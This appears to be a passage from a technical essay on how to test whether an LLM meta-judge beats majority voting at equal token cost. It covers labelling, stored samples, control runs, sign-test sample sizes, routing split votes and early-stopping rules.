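Morandi compared RTLC's critic with a vote over the same ten samples. That comparison slightly favours the critic, because its call uses tokens that could have gone to more votes. In a fairer test, the developer collects cases with objective labels, stores one set of samples for every method to use, gives the vote the same total token budget as the meta-judge, and reports w, c and d as well as accuracy.

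### Labels and stored samples

The labels have to come from outside the judges, for example from a unit test, a known answer, or people who haven't seen the verdicts. Agreement with a very large vote is not a substitute, because it can show that a judge is stable without showing that it is right. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single trial matched the verdict of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and it took about three trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

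Wrong labels do the most damage on the cases that matter for this test. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues took a 990-item subset and had a team member recheck every item that either Jev or GPT-6 Astra seemed to get wrong. The team member didn't see the labels or verdicts. On HaluEval, a set of answers with and without made-up facts, both models had apparently failed on 26 of the rechecked answers, and on 24 of those the evidence didn't support the label. A mislabelled case looks like a unanimous error. It raises w, and it lowers c because a meta-judge that gives the right verdict is marked wrong.

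The developer then draws more samples per case than any method needs, perhaps 30, and saves each sample's verdict, full text, answer order and token count. If every method uses this store, sampling luck affects them all alike, and the developer can estimate the accuracy of a vote of any size by averaging over many subsets. Nie and colleagues resampled their recorded judgments 2,000 times. On the Putnam proofs with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong proofs rejected had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for voting and 14.3 points for OSVerify, so a single draw could have been badly misleading.

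Choosing prompts, vote counts and thresholds requires a separate set of labelled cases, and the baseline should be tuned as much as the meta-judge. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter judging prompt on their agentic-coding rubrics. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The largest gain from voting among their six judges was 4.5 points. A developer who tunes only the meta-judge's prompt could easily credit the meta-judge with a gain that a better prompt for the first judge would also have produced.

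### How many votes the meta-judge's tokens buy

Suppose the instructions, question and two answers take 1,000 tokens. Ten samples each read this material and write a 500-token rationale, using 15,000 tokens in total. The synthesis call reads the same material and all ten rationales, which come to 6,000 tokens, and writes 700 more, bringing the pipeline to 21,700. The 6,700 tokens used by the synthesis call would be enough for about 4.5 more votes at 1,500 tokens each.

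Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost five times as much, each vote costs the same as 3,500 input tokens and the synthesis call the same as 9,500, or 2.7 votes. Longer cases also raise the cost of each extra vote, because the judge has to read the case again.

| Length of the case (tokens) | Extra votes, counting all tokens | Extra votes, by price |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
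| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 49,000 (about the average in Peng and colleagues' coding records) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Counting calls, as Wen and colleagues did to match effort, would give one extra vote in every row.

With two possible verdicts, an even number of votes with a fair tie-break is exactly as accurate on average as one vote fewer. Morandi broke ties in favour of the first sample, so the ten-vote baseline was only as accurate as nine votes. At equal price, the invented pipeline's baseline is 12 votes, which is as accurate as 11.

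Because extra votes can lower accuracy, the baseline should be the voting setup within the budget that does best on the tuning cases. The voting threshold should be tuned on those cases too. Nie and colleagues' baseline caught 19.7% of the wrong Putnam proofs under the 5% limit on false rejections when it rejected a proof only if all 16 GPT-OSS-120B runs did. With a tuned threshold, it caught 38.4%.

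Token counts per case leave out training and waiting time. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, Nie and colleagues' trained validator rejected 94.8% of the wrong proofs and the untrained one 86.2%, but a developer has to spread the training cost over future cases. Votes can run in parallel, but a synthesis call has to wait for them. Morandi's ten samples took a median of 8.3 seconds together, and the critic added about five seconds.

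### Reading the rationales or just more compute?

A meta-judge that beats the equal-cost vote is worth using, but it may do so without using the rationales. Five control runs on the same stored samples can show where the gain comes from.

| What the meta-judge receives | If it does as well as the full pipeline | If it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the tally, such as 7–3 | The rationales added nothing to the count | The rationales contain something useful |
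| The case and the rationales, with no verdicts or counts | The gain comes from the arguments | The meta-judge was relying on the count |
| The case and rationales from other cases | The gain comes from a longer prompt or a second look | The content of the rationales matters |
| The case alone, with a longer allowance for reasoning | One long call can replace the pipeline | The samples help |
| The same rationales, read by a different model | The gain doesn't depend on one particular reader | The first reader has a skill that the second lacks |

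Hiding the verdicts is hard because a rationale that praises B throughout reveals its verdict. The developer can show equal numbers of rationales for each side, but only when the vote is split. In the jacket case, this means three for A and three of the seven for B.

For the third control, the borrowed rationales should have the same length and vote split as the real ones, so that only their relevance changes. Borrowed rationales may also distract the meta-judge. If it does worse with them than with the case alone, some of the drop from real to borrowed rationales comes from distraction and doesn't show that the real rationales were useful.

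The long call should get the same token budget as the whole pipeline. Morandi's single call with self-critique used about twice the plain prompt's output tokens, far fewer than the full pipeline, so it doesn't show whether one long call could match RTLC. That is a serious possibility, given how much GPT-5.6 gained from longer reasoning on JudgeBench.

If the reader is a different model from the judge, it also has to judge the cases without the rationales. If it scores 90% both with and without them, the developer has found a better judge, but the rationales haven't helped. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that another strong model can help on their kind of task. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on agentic coding. If that overlap is shared errors divided by all errors either model made, each model was right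 on roughly two-thirds or more of another's errors. Kohli's results on other tasks were much less encouraging, so this benefit may not carry over.

### How many cases the test needs

Only cases where the vote and the meta-judge disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. With two possible verdicts, exactly one method is right in each disagreement. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the paired sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the meta-judge is right in 21 of 30 disagreements, that probability is 4%, which is moderate evidence that it is better. If it is right in 20, the probability is 10%. With more than two possible verdicts, cases that both methods get wrong are also excluded, even if their verdicts differ.

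Suppose the methods disagree on 7% of cases, about the rate Morandi reports, and the meta-judge is truly one point better. It then rescues 4% of cases and damages 3%, so it wins 4/7, or 57.1%, of the disagreements. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

m = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.571 × 0.429)) / (0.571 − 0.5)]² ≈ 382

disagreements. At a 7% rate, that takes about 5,500 cases. A two-point gain needs about 1,350 cases and a three-point gain about 600.

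A 350-case benchmark such as JudgeBench would give 24 or 25 disagreements. With 24, the meta-judge has to win at least 18 to pass the test, and a meta-judge that is truly one point better would do that only about 6% of the time. The gain would have to be about four points for the test to be likely to detect it. Drawing more samples per case doesn't fix this, because the benchmark has too few cases.

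To save money, a developer can run both methods on 5,500 unlabelled cases and label only the roughly 385 where they disagree, since the sign test doesn't use the others. Ideally, the labellers can't see which method gave which verdict. The gain is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by 5,500. Estimating w, c and d also requires labels for a random sample of the cases where the methods agree.

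Two mistakes make a result look stronger than it is. The first is checking the p-value repeatedly and stopping as soon as it falls below 5%. To avoid this, the developer should fix the number of cases in advance. The second is treating related cases as independent, such as ten rubrics applied to the same coding record. Li and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, to compute their confidence intervals.

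### Sending only split votes to the meta-judge

A common way to save money is to call the second stage only when the first-stage verdicts differ. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides the case when their labels differ. According to the paper, each request contains the case material and the judging instructions, so Astra may be judging without reading the other judgments.

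Skipping the synthesis call on unanimous cases saves little with ten samples from one judge. In the invented pipeline, that call is 21% of the price. In the earlier worked example of easy and hard cases, ten samples are unanimous on 30% of the cases, so skipping synthesis on those cases would save about 6% of the price.

Stopping the sampling early saves much more. Suppose the judge gives three verdicts, and the pipeline draws the other seven and calls the meta-judge only if those three differ. In the same example, the first three agree on 69% of cases, and the average cost falls by 53%. But on 10.3% of all cases, the first three agree on the wrong verdict and the meta-judge is never called. With a perfect meta-judge, the pipeline's accuracy would fall from 97.9% to 89.7%, which is still well above the vote's 80%.

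Real judges also make unanimous errors. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines a panel of three judges on claims with conflicting evidence, where the right verdict was to report the conflict. The panel wrongly took one side on 27 claims. It was unanimous on 14 of them, which a meta-judge that saw only split votes would have missed. On the other 13, one judge reported the conflict and was outvoted. A stricter rule, under which one report of a conflict was enough to stop the panel from taking a side, caught 89.3% of the conflicting cases. But it was right on only 67.0% of the claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, compared with 78.0% for a single direct judgment.

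The harm from the blind spot depends on what the second stage could have done with the unanimous cases. Li and colleagues routed cases by the probability Jev assigned to its verdict. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where that probability was 1. Sending those items to GPT-6 would have changed almost nothing, although both models were wrong on about 2% of them by the supplied labels. A developer whose second stage can run code or look up facts should also send it a random sample of the unanimous cases.

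On 1,610 test pairs, Li and colleagues' system sent 31% to GPT-6 and scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of what GPT-6 alone would cost. On two new, harder sets, it sent 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the fee. GPT-6 acts here as a stronger judge rather than a meta-judge, but the problem of deciding which cases to send is the same.

They set the threshold using about 100 labelled cases per task. Choosing the cheapest threshold that looked accurate enough on those cases gave a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to be high enough reduced the risk to about 5%. Jev was wrong on 7.9% of its confident verdicts when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

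### Rules for stopping early

*BARS* (2026) summarises several rules for deciding when to stop sampling. One stops when the last few verdicts are the same, another when the leading verdict is so far ahead that more votes are unlikely to change the result, and a third weights each vote by the model's confidence. The BARS method works within a fixed budget and can decline to name a majority. All of these rules are designed to find the judge's most common verdict. In the jacket case that verdict is B, which is wrong, so they reach the wrong answer sooner.

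Adaptive sampling can also make evaluation cheaper. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling the test items whose results are still uncertain and stops sampling the others. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs, depending on the setting, and reached equivalent overall conclusions. This would reduce the cost of storing samples, but it can't make up for having too few cases.

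A developer with several judges can use a small labelled set to choose which to call. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, add a judge only if it improves predictions on held-out cases by more than a set amount, given the judges already chosen. They call some judges only for kinds of case that the program can recognise before making the call. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice which answer follows the instructions, the procedure took 3.5 calls per case and was right 73.3% of the time. The best single judge scored 68.2% and a flat panel of all seven scored 66.9%. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, the procedure stopped after one judge.

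The flat panel was a weak baseline, however. Zhu and colleagues also tried better ways of combining every judge's output, and the best of these methods had a lower prediction error than the selective policy in nine of ten settings, at two to seven times the cost. The selective policy is therefore mainly a way to save money.

### Matching the method to the case

The evidence behind this table is strongest for checking errors in proofs and weakest for synthesis on two-way verdicts. For every row but the first, the equal-cost test should come before the method is used.

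| Verdict | Votes | Labels | Budget | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or a few options | Mostly unanimous and usually right | None, or a few to check | Low | One call, or a plain vote of three to five |
| Two or a few options | Often split, with sound reasons in the minority | A few hundred | Moderate, and a delay is acceptable | Synthesis on the split votes, compared with one longer call |
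| A list of errors or free text | Hard to count, because each judge finds different things | A few dozen or more | Moderate | The union of the findings, then synthesis if false alarms are costly |
| Valid or invalid, for a long proof or solution | Sound work often gets rejected | About 100 valid examples to set the threshold | High per case | Checking each alleged error separately |
| Preferences or scores | Split, and the same kinds of mistake recur | Many thousands | High at first, lower per case | A trained filter |
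| Any | Unanimous and wrong | Enough to discover the problem | Depends on the source | A reference answer, code execution, search or a different model |
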